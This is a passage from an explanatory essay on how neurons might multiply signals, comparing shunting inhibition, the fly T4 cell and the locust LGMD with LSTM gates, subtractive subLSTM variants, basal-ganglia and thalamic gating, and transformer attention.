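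Other simulations gave similar results. *Reduction of anion reversal potential subverts the inhibitory control of firing rate* found that shunting had little effect on the firing rate of a model spinal cord neuron, although it weakened the voltage response in the expected way when the researchers removed the channels that produce spikes. Patel and Burdakov (2015), in *Mechanisms of Gain Control by Voltage-Gated Channels in Intrinsically-Firing Neurons*, measured gain as the slope of the curve that relates a cell's firing rate to its input. In their model neuron, voltage-gated potassium channels lowered the gain and voltage-gated calcium channels raised it, while passive channels did not change it.

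Chance and colleagues tested the argument on pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex. They used a computer to inject the current that extra open channels would have carried. In eight cells, a steady shunting conductance shifted the curve sideways without changing its slope, as Holt and Koch had predicted.

Neurons in a living cortex receive a constant, irregular barrage of inputs that is missing in a brain slice. Chance and colleagues imitated it with 7,000 excitatory and 3,000 inhibitory pulses per second, balanced so that their average effects roughly cancelled. Raising both rates together increases the shunting and makes the voltage noisier. Noise can push a weakly driven cell over the threshold but makes less difference to a cell that is already firing fast, so it flattens the curve by raising the low end more than the high end. The shunting shifts the flatter curve towards higher inputs,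 and the combined effect is close to division.

In one cell, each additional nanoampere of driving current added 34.4 spikes per second without the barrage, 25.2 with the standard barrage, 17.5 with twice the standard rates, and 12.7 with three times those rates. Gain declined consistently in 15 of 18 cells, and the average gain changed by more than a factor of two. In some cells the curve also shifted, so the effect was not always purely multiplicative.

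In simulations with noise alone, shunting divides the firing rate only modestly. The division becomes much stronger if the dendrites also saturate, meaning their voltage gets so close to the excitatory E that further excitation adds little. *Presynaptic inhibition rapidly stabilises recurrent excitation in the face of plasticity* (2020) summarises the dispute similarly, describing shunting as subtractive unless assumptions about noise or saturation hold.

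The effect of inhibition also depends on where the synapses are. *Nonlinear multiplicative dendritic integration in neuron and network models* (2013) explains that inhibition near the cell body can block excitation arriving from further out, whereas excitation near the cell body can bypass inhibition further out. *The contribution of synaptic location to inhibitory gain control in pyramidal cells* found, in recordings from the rat hippocampus, that the relative positions of inhibition and excitation determine how inhibition changes a cell's response curve.

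A cell's other channels can even turn division into subtraction. In the model neuron of *Gain control with A-type potassium current* (2018), the same inhibition divided the firing rate at one density of a potassium channel and subtracted from it when that density was doubled. Shunting synapses alone therefore don't show that a circuit multiplies. Some proposed cortical counterparts of LSTM avoid this problem by using subtractive gates.

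Holt and Koch's objection may not apply to the fly result, but Groschner and colleagues did not settle this because they measured the T4 cell's voltage, not its output. The objection depends on spikes that repeatedly reset the voltage, so it does not apply to neurons that release transmitter in proportion to their voltage, as many small neurons in insect visual systems do. If T4 cells work this way, their output should preserve the product, although a threshold for releasing transmitter could distort it. The product might be lost if T4 cells rely on spikes instead.

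The behavioural tests show that the receptor affects the circuit's output, but losing either a divisive or a subtractive signal could make flies turn too strongly. A better test would measure the T4 cell's effect on its targets at several levels of excitation, with and without inhibition from Mi9.

### Multiplying with logarithms in the locust

In one locust neuron, the conversion into spikes seems to help with the multiplication. The lobula giant movement detector (LGMD) responds strongly to objects on a collision course with the animal. Hatsopoulos, Gabbiani and Laurent (1995), in *Elementary computation of object approach by a wide-field visual neuron*, found that a simple product describes its responses:

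rate ∝ θ′ × exp(−αθ)

Here θ is the angle that the object fills in the locust's view, θ′ is how fast this angle grows, and α is a constant. As the object approaches, θ′ rises and drives up the firing rate. The exponential factor shrinks as the object fills more of the view, and eventually brings the rate down. The firing rate always peaks a fixed time after the object reaches a particular angular size, whatever its real size and speed. In one locust, the peak came 25 milliseconds after the object filled 17°.

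Gabbiani, Krapp and colleagues (2002), in *Multiplicative computation in a visual neuron sensitive to looming*, tried to fit the firing rates with sums of excitation and inhibition and failed, whereas the product fitted well. They proposed that the cell uses logarithms, as a slide rule does:

θ′ × exp(−αθ) = exp(log θ′ − αθ)

On this account, excitation represents the logarithm of the speed and inhibition represents the size. The dendrites only have to subtract inhibition from excitation, and the conversion from voltage to firing rate exponentiates the difference.

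Two experiments support parts of the proposal. When Gabbiani and colleagues blocked the inhibitory synapses on the LGMD itself, its response to approaching objects became stronger and peaked later. So at least some of the inhibition must act within this cell rather than on the neurons that feed it. They also compared the cell's voltage with its firing rate. The cube of the voltage best described the rate in 7 of 10 neurons, and the sixth power, which is closer to an exponential, did so in one other.

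Cubing the voltage only approximates multiplication. With an exponential, lowering the voltage by 1 unit always multiplies the rate by 0.37. With a cube, a fall from 4 units to 3 multiplies it by 0.42, but a fall from 2 to 1 multiplies it by 0.125, so the same inhibition would remove a larger share of a weak response than of a strong one. Gabbiani and colleagues suggest that part of the exponential may arise earlier in the cell, or that the multiplication is only approximate. They also did not show directly that the excitation is logarithmic. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* (2010) proposes instead that the network feeding the LGMD produces the nonlinear response.

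### Owls, gaze and the dendrites of pyramidal cells

A barn owl locates prey by sound. The difference in arrival time between its ears gives the horizontal direction, and the difference in loudness gives the vertical one. Certain neurons in its midbrain respond to a particular combination of the two. José Luis Peña and Masakazu Konishi reported in 2001 that the voltage of these neurons fits the product of the two signals better than their sum.

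Multiplying its inputs makes the owl's neuron more selective than adding them would. Suppose one sound scores 0.9 for matching the neuron's preferred timing but only 0.1 for matching its preferred loudness difference, while another sound scores 0.5 on both. The scores add up to 1 for each sound, but their product is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second. It is not clear how the owl's neurons multiply. In 2022, Groschner and colleagues still regarded the locust's LGMD as an exception, because the biophysics of multiplication in other single neurons remained largely unexplained.

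Another well-known example comes from the parietal cortex of monkeys, where many neurons respond to objects at a particular place on the retina. In 1985 Richard Andersen, Greg Essick and Ralph Siegel reported that the direction of gaze changes how strongly these neurons respond but not which place they prefer. This is gain modulation, in which one input changes the strength of a neuron's response to another without changing what the neuron responds to. Researchers call the pattern of scaling across gaze directions a gain field.

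Gain fields could help the brain work out where an object is relative to the head. If the eyes point 20° to the left and an object appears 10° to the right of the centre of gaze, the object is 10° to the left of straight ahead. If the neurons in a group respond most to different places on the retina, and gaze direction scales their responses in different ways, later neurons can find this position by taking weighted sums of those responses.

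In 1996 Emilio Salinas and Larry Abbott showed that recurrent connections can produce approximately multiplicative gain fields in a network of model neurons, even though each neuron only adds its inputs. Alternatively, gain fields could arise within single cells through a balanced barrage like the one in the experiments of Chance and colleagues. The same mechanism could also explain gain changes under attention.

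Pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex can also change their gain through their upper dendrites, called apical dendrites, which receive many inputs from higher cortical areas. Matthew Larkum, Walter Senn and Hans-Rudolf Lüscher reported in 2004 that input to the distant part of these dendrites increases the gain of layer 5 cells in slices of rat cortex. When the cell fires, a spike also travels back up the dendrite and, together with the input there, opens calcium channels that help the cell fire a burst of further spikes. Input to the upper dendrites therefore has more effect when input to the lower dendrites is already making the cell fire.

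Jarvis, Nikolic and Schultz (2018), in *Neuronal gain modulability is determined by dendritic morphology*, used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell. They changed the balance of excitation and inhibition across the whole cell and measured its response to a separate driving input. The gain did not change when the driving current entered at the cell body, but changed clearly when the current entered at the apical dendrite. With 480 synaptic inputs spread over the dendrites, the change was moderate, and the response levelled off when the inputs fired more than about 20 times per second.

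In the simulation, the apical input is the signal being scaled, the reverse of its role in Larkum's experiment. Still, the simulation suggests that recordings with current injected at the cell body, including those of Chance and colleagues, can miss forms of gain control that depend on the dendrites.

Individual synapses can also respond to a combination of signals. The NMDA receptor, a common glutamate receptor in the mammalian brain, passes current only when glutamate binds to it and other inputs have already raised the membrane voltage enough to unblock its channel. Groschner and colleagues list it among known mechanisms for multiplicative interactions. Unlike the T4 cell's passive membrane, it works only when the voltage reaches a certain range.

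### How these products differ from those in software

A software gate can usually close almost completely, and the gates that Qiu and colleagues added to attention stayed mostly shut. The T4 cell's resistance, by contrast, rises by less than half during preferred motion. If its voltage were proportional to its resistance, an excitatory signal would produce about two-thirds as much voltage before the rise as at the peak. In the rat cell described above, the strongest barrage reduced the gain to 37% of its original value. Neurons can silence one another completely, but strong inhibition often does this by subtraction rather than by scaling the signal.

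Signals in software can also be negative, and a bilinear layer returns a positive number when both of its factors are negative. Conductances and firing rates cannot fall below zero, so a brain that needs to multiply signed quantities has to divide the work among several cells. The fly does something like this for changes in brightness, with T4 cells handling increases and T5 cells handling decreases.

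A neuron can multiply only signals that reach it through suitable synapses, whereas a programmer can multiply any two numbers in a network. In *Nonlinear computations in spiking neural networks through multiplicative synapses*, Nardin, Phillips and colleagues (2021) designed spiking networks in which every neuron can multiply any pair of its inputs. Such a network of N neurons needs on the order of N³ parameters, as the bilinear form does. Nardin and colleagues consider products of three or more signals at a single synapse unlikely in biology, and show that successive layers can build these products by multiplying pairs. Connecting each neuron only to the inputs it needs reduces the number of synapses.

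The known biological multipliers have very specific wiring. A T4 cell needs its Mi9 inputs at one end of the dendrite, its excitatory inputs in the middle and the right chloride channel in its membrane. Development seems to provide most of this arrangement. *Population morphology implies a common developmental blueprint for Drosophila motion detectors* (2026) describes the lopsided shape of T4 and T5 dendrites as essential to their direction selectivity and concludes that both types grow according to a common plan. According to *Homotypic dendritic interactions constrain growth and receptor distribution in Drosophila T4 neurons* (2026), contact between neighbouring T4 cells limits the growth of their dendrites and affects where their receptors lie, but does not affect which way the dendrites point or how the cells function. The locust's LGMD, another of these multipliers, is a single large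 cell that researchers can identify in every animal.

Like a T4 cell, a SwiGLU layer multiplies fixed pairs of signals, but its weights usually start random, and training determines what each factor represents. There is no evidence that a T4 cell can learn to multiply a different pair. Gain control in the mammalian cortex may be more flexible, because any pathway that strengthens the balanced barrage of excitation and inhibition onto a cell could lower its gain, and learning could change which pathways do so. This scales the cell's response to all its driving inputs together, so it resembles a single gate on a unit's output more than a separate gate on each connection.

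## Memory gates and their proposed counterparts in the brain

An LSTM needs separate multiplicative factors for each of its memory cells, so the single factor of cortical gain control would not be enough. Some of the LSTM's factors also have to stay almost exactly at 1 for as long as a memory lasts.

### The LSTM equations

An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time. At step t it receives a list of inputs xₜ, such as the numbers that represent a word, along with its own outputs from the previous step, hₜ₋₁. Each unit has a memory cell that stores one number and three gates that control the cell. Every gate is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, so its value lies between 0 and 1:

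forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

The W's and U's are matrices of learned weights, and the b's are learned constants. A fourth weighted sum produces the new content that the cell might store. It goes through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

zₜ = tanh(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

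The memory cell then combines its old content with the new:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

Despite its name, the forget gate keeps the old content when it is 1 and erases it when it is 0. Finally, the output gate controls how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network:

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Yang and Wang trained an LSTM with a single unit on a simple memory task. The network received a new random number at every step. One signal marked when to store the current number, and another marked when to output the stored number. The trained unit did this almost perfectly over modest delays. The table follows one number through an idealised version, in which the gates reach exactly 0 and 1.

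| Step | New content z | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Memory c | Output gate o | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, store | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, hold | −0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, hold | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, release | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 |

The output at step 4 is the tanh of 0.5, from which later layers can recover the original number.

A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so a real LSTM slowly loses what it stores. With the forget gate at 0.99, a stored value of 0.5 shrinks to 0.18 after 100 steps, and with the gate at 0.999 it shrinks only to 0.45.

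### Why engineers added gates

The gates solved a training problem called the vanishing gradient problem. Training adjusts a network's weights by calculating how a small change at one step would affect the error at a later step. In an ordinary recurrent network, this effect passes through the recurrent weights once per step. In a network with one unit and a recurrent weight of 0.9, the effect falls to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, even before counting the nonlinear function, so the network learns almost nothing from events that far back. A weight of 1.1 makes the effect grow almost 14,000-fold, but Irie and Gershman (2025) note in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that engineers can easily deal with this by capping large gradients.

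In an LSTM, the effect can also travel through the memory cell, where only the forget gate multiplies it at each step. The original 1997 design had no forget gate, so this factor was always 1. Felix Gers and colleagues added the gate in 2000 so that a cell could clear its contents.

Vanishing gradients are a problem only for networks that learn by sending errors back through time, which the brain probably does not do. But a memory system needs some kind of gate however it learns. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly explain in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory* that working memory has to resist distraction and take in new information quickly, and that these demands conflict unless something switches between them.

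Some recent language models keep the LSTM's memory update and drop most of the rest. State-space models are recurrent networks whose memory update has no nonlinear function, and the best known is Mamba, by Albert Gu and Tri Dao. Irie and Gershman show that its core update has the same form as the LSTM's:

sₜ = rₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ xₜ

Here s is the memory and r is the forget gate. The gates depend only on the current input or the last few inputs, not on the network's previous output. A computer can therefore process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel, which it cannot do for an LSTM. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano combines Mamba layers, which use gates of this kind, with attention.

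This simplification limits what the memory can do. An LSTM can flip a stored value between two settings each time a pulse arrives, because its gates can depend on its previous output. In a state-space cell, r and i don't depend on the stored value, so flipping it between two settings would require r to be −1, which is impossible for a gate between 0 and 1. But the simplified gates would be easier to build in a brain, because they need no connections from the memory cells back to the gates.

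### What a literal version would require

Neurons store, hold and release information in roughly the way the table shows. In a standard experiment that Hazy and colleagues describe, a monkey stares at a central point while a light flashes to one side, and after a delay it looks towards where the light was. Some neurons in its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fire throughout the delay. Many of the neurons that carry the cortex's output fire only when it is time to respond.

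The LSTM's equations are much harder to find in this circuit. Yang and Wang do not explain in detail why they find LSTMs hard to relate to neural circuits, but one obstacle is the number of gates. A layer with 650 memory cells has 1,950 gates. If it also has 650 inputs, it has about 3.4 million weights, and three-quarters of them are used only to compute gates. Each gate has to affect only one memory cell, but a typical inhibitory neuron in the cortex contacts many nearby cells. If every gate were an inhibitory neuron and every memory cell a pyramidal cell, inhibitory neurons would outnumber excitatory ones by three to one, whereas in the cortex excitatory neurons are the majority by roughly four to one. The ratio would be closer to the cortex's if each memory cell corresponded to a group of pyramidal cells that share their gates.

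Holding a number steady is also difficult, because a neuron's activity fades within tens of milliseconds unless other neurons keep exciting it. If activity decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds (the time it takes to fall to 37% of its starting value), and a group of neurons feeds a fraction w of its activity back to itself, the group's time constant is 20/(1 − w) milliseconds. This is 200 milliseconds when w is 0.9 and 2 seconds when w is 0.99. A time constant of 10 seconds requires w to be 0.998, and if w is above 1 the activity grows instead of fading.

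The brain seems to manage this for at least some quantities. Yang and Wang describe experiments in which monkeys felt a vibration and had to compare it with another a few seconds later. During the delay, prefrontal neurons fired at rates that rose or fell steadily with the frequency of the first vibration. Other memories may need less precision. Hazy and colleagues describe how NMDA receptors act like switches that keep active neurons active, while a type of inhibitory channel keeps silent neurons silent. A group of such neurons corrects small errors by returning to the nearest stable pattern, so it can hold only one of a limited set of patterns, whereas an LSTM cell can store an arbitrary number.

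The forget gate is also hard to match in the brain, because the input has to set how fast the memory leaks. *Theory of Gating in Recurrent Neural Networks* analyses a network in which a gate multiplies the rate at which each unit changes. Membranes do something similar, since a cell with more open channels responds faster and forgets sooner. But to stretch a time constant from 20 milliseconds to 10 seconds, the membrane's resistance would have to rise 500-fold, and in the fly's T4 cell, motion raises it by less than half.

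Changing the strength of recurrent excitation is more practical. If w is 0.95, the memory has a time constant of 400 milliseconds. Scaling w up by 5% lengthens it to 8 seconds, and halving w shortens it to 38 milliseconds. A signal that multiplies recurrent excitation by a modest factor could therefore act as a forget gate. It would have to be precise, though, because scaling w up by 6% instead of 5% would make the activity grow without limit in this simple model.

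*Neuromodulation–inspired gated associative memory networks* explores another candidate, neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules that active neurons release. In the model, they multiply the target neuron's response and change how quickly it integrates its inputs. The model assumes there are many different neuropeptides, so that different sources can control different targets. This assumption is based partly on the worm *C. elegans*. But neuropeptides usually act over seconds or minutes, which is too slow for a gate that has to change with every word.

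### Replacing multiplication with subtraction

*Cortical microcircuits as gated-recurrent neural networks* (Costa, Shillingford and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the cortex has gates like the LSTM's, except that they subtract instead of multiplying. The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. In the proposal, pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, or excitatory cells in layer 4, carry the new content z. They excite pyramidal cells in layer 5, which also excite one another and so hold the memory. One LSTM memory cell corresponds to a local network of these cells.

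In Costa and colleagues' proposed network, the subLSTM, the input and output gates are basket cells, inhibitory neurons that contact pyramidal cells near the cell body. Their inhibition normally cancels the excitation, so new signals do not disturb the memory. A gate opens when the inhibition weakens.

| Quantity | LSTM | subLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gates f, i and o | σ(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b) | σ(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b) |
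| New content zₜ | tanh(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b) | σ(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b) |
| Memory cₜ | fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ | fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − iₜ |
| Output hₜ | oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | σ(cₜ) − oₜ |

W, R and b stand for different learned weights in each equation. Costa and colleagues justify the subtraction by citing Holt and Koch's argument that shunting inhibition subtracts from firing rates, though it does so only under certain conditions. They also argue that subtractive gates interfere less with the error signals used in training.

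A subtractive gate blocks a signal completely only if the gate's value equals the signal's. If the signal z and the gate i are both 0.8, nothing enters the memory. If z is 0.3 and i is still 0.8, the memory loses 0.5. An LSTM gate at 0 would block both signals completely, because it multiplies them. A ReLU would set the negative result to 0, but the subLSTM's memory has no such cut-off. Training can avoid this problem by making i follow z, or by having the context push z close to 0.

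The output gate has a subtler problem, because the value of o that silences a unit depends on the number in the unit's memory. If the memory holds 0.5, σ(c) is 0.62, so o has to be 0.62, whereas a memory of −0.5 requires an o of 0.38. But the network computes o from the current input and its previous outputs, and a silenced unit outputs 0 whatever number it has stored. Unless other units carry a copy of that number, the network can't compute the o that would keep the unit silent.

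The main version of the subLSTM still multiplies the memory by the forget gate, which is the gate that has to scale most exactly. Costa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a leak controlled by the input may be biologically unrealistic, and they test a second version, the fix-subLSTM, in which each unit has a constant decay rate learned in training. Its input and output "gates" are ordinary weighted-sum units that feed into the memory and the output with a fixed weight of −1. This version therefore never multiplies two signals together, and its scores show how well a recurrent memory can work without doing so.

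Costa and colleagues compared the networks on three tasks. In one, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, over 784 steps, and then named the digit. With 100 units each, all the networks reached similar accuracy. The other two tasks were to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a set of texts with 929,000 training words, and in Wikitext-2, which has 2 million training words from Wikipedia. Scores on these two tasks are perplexities. A perplexity of 64 means that the network was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely words.

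| Text | Units | LSTM | subLSTM | fix-subLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 10 | 215.93 | 222.80 | 213.86 |
| Penn Treebank | 100 | 88.39 | 91.46 | 91.84 |
| Penn Treebank | 200 | 74.60 | 79.59 | 81.97 |
| Penn Treebank | 650 | 64.34 | 76.17 | 70.58 |
| Wikitext-2 | 10 | 271.44 | 268.33 | 259.89 |
| Wikitext-2 | 100 | 102.77 | 103.36 | 105.06 |
| Wikitext-2 | 200 | 86.15 | 89.00 | 94.33 |
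| Wikitext-2 | 650 | 74.27 | 78.92 | 79.49 |

Costa and colleagues describe the subLSTM's perplexities as "similar" to the LSTM's, which is fair for the small networks but not for the largest ones. On Penn Treebank, the subLSTM's perplexity is 3.5% higher than the LSTM's at 100 units, 6.7% higher at 200 and 18% higher at 650. On Wikitext-2 the gap also widens, from 0.6% to 6.3%. The fix-subLSTM's perplexity is 10% higher than the LSTM's on Penn Treebank at the largest size and 7% higher on Wikitext-2. By comparison, replacing ReLU with SwiGLU in Shazeer's transformers lowered perplexity by about 4%. Poor tuning probably does not explain the gaps, because Costa and colleagues searched for the best training settings separately for each network.

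The fix-subLSTM beat the more flexible subLSTM on Penn Treebank at the largest size, which is odd because a forget gate can imitate a constant decay by ignoring its inputs. The cause is more likely to be training, chance or the fix-subLSTM's extra units (it had 750 instead of 650, to match the number of weights). Costa and colleagues report only one score for each network, so small differences mean little. Still, the multiplying forget gate brought the subLSTM no consistent benefit, which suggests that much of the LSTM's advantage comes from multiplication at the input and output gates. But the LSTM also differs in using tanh, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplication.

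The fix-subLSTM is biophysically plausible because it needs only subtraction and a steady decay. Its proposed wiring is less certain. Costa and colleagues put the memory mainly in layer 5, though they allow for additional memory cells in the upper layers. Hazy and colleagues describe a widely accepted account in which pyramidal cells deep in layer 3 of the prefrontal cortex hold the memory. In monkeys, blocking the NMDA receptors of those cells stopped their sustained firing and impaired spatial memory. The networks Costa and colleagues built also do not obey Dale's law, which they leave to later work.

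Learning is a greater weakness of the proposal, because Costa and colleagues trained their networks by backpropagation. Tim Vogels, one of those colleagues, had helped propose a local rule in 2011 by which inhibitory synapses learn to cancel excitation. Such a rule could train a subtractive gate to stay shut, but another mechanism would have to train it when to open. Costa and colleagues also present no recordings of cortical neurons acting as gates. But their proposal makes the testable prediction that changing the activity of basket cells should shift the response curves of memory neurons without altering their slopes.

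### Gating by the basal ganglia

In an older proposal, the gates are outside the cortex, in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to start movements. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus, a nearby structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. When other neurons in the basal ganglia silence these output neurons, the thalamus can excite the cortex, and a movement can begin. O'Reilly and Frank (2006), in *Making working memory work*, modelled how the same release from inhibition could let new information into the prefrontal cortex's working memory.

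Hazy and colleagues illustrate this kind of memory with a task called 1-2-AX, in which a person watches a sequence of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, the target is an A followed by an X, and if it was 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. In the sequence 1, B, A, X, the person has to hold the 1 while the letters in memory change. A gate that opened the whole prefrontal cortex at once would overwrite the digit with the next letter. Hazy and colleagues raise this objection to theories in which the chemical dopamine opens the gate, because dopamine reaches nearly the whole prefrontal cortex. The basal ganglia have many parallel loops with the frontal cortex, so they could update one memory without changing another.

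In O'Reilly and Frank's model, each group of prefrontal neurons has its own gate. *The PBWM Computational Model*, a textbook chapter on the model, describes these groups as separately updatable and shows distinct components for maintaining a memory and for outputting it. The model thus has approximate counterparts of the LSTM's input and output gates. Its gates are essentially open or shut, so they can work by addition with a threshold, without exact multiplication. The memory persists because neurons excite each other, whereas an LSTM keeps its memory by holding a forget gate very close to 1.

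The anatomy of the loops is well established, but the scale at which they gate is not. Hazy and colleagues list this as an open question, with possible answers ranging from single neurons to the entire prefrontal cortex. One gate per neuron is unlikely, since the output structures of the basal ganglia contain far fewer neurons than the prefrontal cortex.

The model's best feature is its account of learning. Brief bursts and dips in dopamine signal whether events turned out better or worse than expected, and they train the basal ganglia to open the gates at useful moments. A synapse could learn by combining this broadcast signal with its own recent activity, which would be much closer to a local learning rule than backpropagation is. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* extends the idea with simulations in which a network of this kind learns through reinforcement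 how to allocate its storage. It learns to store several items in the same prefrontal neurons when that helps, although some precision is lost.

Experiments also link the basal ganglia to updating working memory, but they give little reason to think that the basal ganglia multiply signals. The basal ganglia account explains how a brain could get some of the benefits of an LSTM without implementing its equations.

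### Multiplication between the thalamus and the cortex

The mediodorsal thalamus, which is closely connected to the prefrontal cortex, may come closer to true multiplication. According to *Thalamic regulation of frontal interactions in human cognitive flexibility*, recent studies found that thalamic signals multiply the gain of recurrent connections in the cortex. Control of this kind could lengthen a memory from 400 milliseconds to 8 seconds.

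In 2017 Michael Halassa and colleagues reported that the mediodorsal thalamus helped mice keep a rule in mind during an attention task. It strengthened the connections among prefrontal neurons without signalling which rule applied. Making the thalamus more excitable improved the animals' performance, but doing the same to the whole prefrontal cortex made it worse. If the thalamus only added excitation to the cortex, one might expect the two treatments to have similar effects. The result does not establish exact multiplication, though, because the treatments could have excited different cortical cells.

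Halassa also helped develop a newer model. In *Multiplicative Couplings Facilitate Rapid Learning and Information Gating in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Altrabulsi and colleagues (2025) connected a recurrent network representing the cortex to a feedforward network representing the thalamus. The two networks interact by multiplication, which lets the context gate activity in the recurrent network and amplifies Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. Zhang and colleagues report that learning became 2 to 100 times faster across supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. They used the same mechanism to model decisions that depend on context, working memory and attention, and navigation by the hippocampus and a neighbouring area.

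The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the task. *Multiplicative thalamocortical couplings facilitate rapid computation and cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Halassa and Chen, 2025), a conference abstract, reports a five- to tenfold gain on tasks where the context switches and rewards are uncertain. On two standard control problems, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole, the gain was only one- to twofold. Faster learning in a simulation suggests why a brain might benefit from such a mechanism, but does not show that the brain has one. Adding a thalamus may also help for reasons other than multiplication. *Mediodorsal thalamus regulates task uncertainty to enable cognitive flexibility* reports that adding a feedforward thalamus to a recurrent model of the prefrontal cortex improved the model's working memory and its handling of unclear cues.

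The biophysics remains uncertain. *Thalamic regulation of frontal interactions in human cognitive flexibility* suggests that the thalamus acts through inhibitory neurons in the cortex, which could divide, subtract or disinhibit, depending on where they make contact. The model's wiring is easier to accept, because one coordinated signal changes the behaviour of the whole recurrent network, which takes far fewer connections than a separate gate for every memory cell. However, such a signal cannot replace one memory while protecting another, as the 1-2-AX task requires.

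Learning may also be simpler, because in the same model only the connections from the cortex to the thalamus learn, while those from the thalamus to the cortex are random and fixed. The multiplicative signal can still select a suitable mode of operation for each context, and it makes new learning less likely to overwrite old learning. An LSTM's gates can change at every word, whereas a thalamic signal of this kind would stay the same until the context changed.

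## Attention in transformers and attention in the brain

An LSTM has a fixed number of memory cells, so its gates have to select what to store before it has read the later words that determine what matters. A transformer keeps a record of every token and selects afterwards, through attention. Biological attention also selects, by strengthening some neural responses relative to others according to what matters to the animal. It seems to involve multiplication too, but the two kinds of attention differ in which signals they multiply and how large the effects are.

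### How transformer attention works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, x. Three matrices of learned weights turn this list into three others:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

The query q determines which other tokens count as relevant to this one. The key k determines which queries this token matches, and the value v is the content it can pass on. All three are ordinary weighted sums.

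To process the current token, a language model compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far, including its own. Each comparison is a dot product and gives a score sᵢ = q · kᵢ. The softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the output is the average of the values with those weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

y = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Suppose the query is (1, 0) and there are two stored tokens, whose values are single numbers.

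| Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 10 | 8.8 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 20 | 2.4 |

The output is 11.2. With the query (0, 1), the weights would swap and the output would be 18.8, although nothing in the store has changed. (In practice, transformers divide the scores by the square root of the key's length before the softmax. The example leaves this out.)

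Attention multiplies computed signals in two places. The score multiplies the query by the key, and the average multiplies each weight by a value.

The size of the query matters as well as its direction. Doubling it to (2, 0) raises the larger weight to 0.98, and halving it lowers that weight to 0.73. Medepalli, Singh and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with adjustable gains in *Tutorial 3*, a lesson from the online school Neuromatch Academy. Small gains spread the weights evenly, and large gains concentrate them on a few inputs. They illustrate the purpose of attention with the word "cookies", which means one thing after "I ate two" and another after "This website uses". Attention lets "ate" or "website" contribute to the representation of "cookies", because the transformer adds the output y to the token's original list of numbers.

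### What a brain would need to do the same

The store of keys and values has no obvious counterpart in the brain. Irie and Gershman describe it as two matrices that gain a column with every token. In a model of GPT-3's size, this adds about 2.4 million numbers per token across all the layers. Adding a column leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the model can retrieve an old item as precisely as a recent one. The brain cannot grow a new group of neurons for each word, and memories that share neurons and synapses tend to interfere with one another. Transformers have a maximum text length, beyond which they discard the oldest tokens, so a brain would need only a finite number of slots, but it would still need a way to direct each new item to an empty slot without changing the full ones.

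Attention also compares every token with all the tokens before it. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a single head computes about 2.1 million scores, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. In GPT-3, each head's keys have 128 entries, so scoring the last token of such a text takes about 262,000 multiplications of two computed signals per head. Known biological multipliers, such as the fly's T4 cell, combine only a few inputs, which, unlike the entries of queries and keys, cannot be negative.

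The softmax creates a further difficulty because each weight depends on every score, so a circuit would have to add up signals from the whole store and send the total back to each item. Inhibitory neurons do something similar on a smaller scale, since they can collect input from many neighbours and inhibit them all in return. This kind of normalisation is therefore one of the easier steps to imagine in a brain, as long as the store is in one place.

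Finally, a transformer uses the same query, key and value matrices for every token. If different groups of neurons held different tokens, and each group computed its own query, key and value, the brain would need many copies of the same synaptic strengths, as it would for a convolutional network. This problem largely disappears when words arrive one at a time, because a single circuit could process each word in turn and send the results to the store. It is harder to avoid in vision, where all parts of a scene reach the eye together.

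Some researchers have proposed specific circuits that could meet these requirements. Others start from linear attention, which does not keep a separate record of each token.

### How attention changes neural responses

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". In the standard experiment on visual attention, a monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while a cue indicates where something relevant is likely to appear. The image on the retina is the same whichever location the monkey attends to, so any difference in a neuron's response must come from attention.

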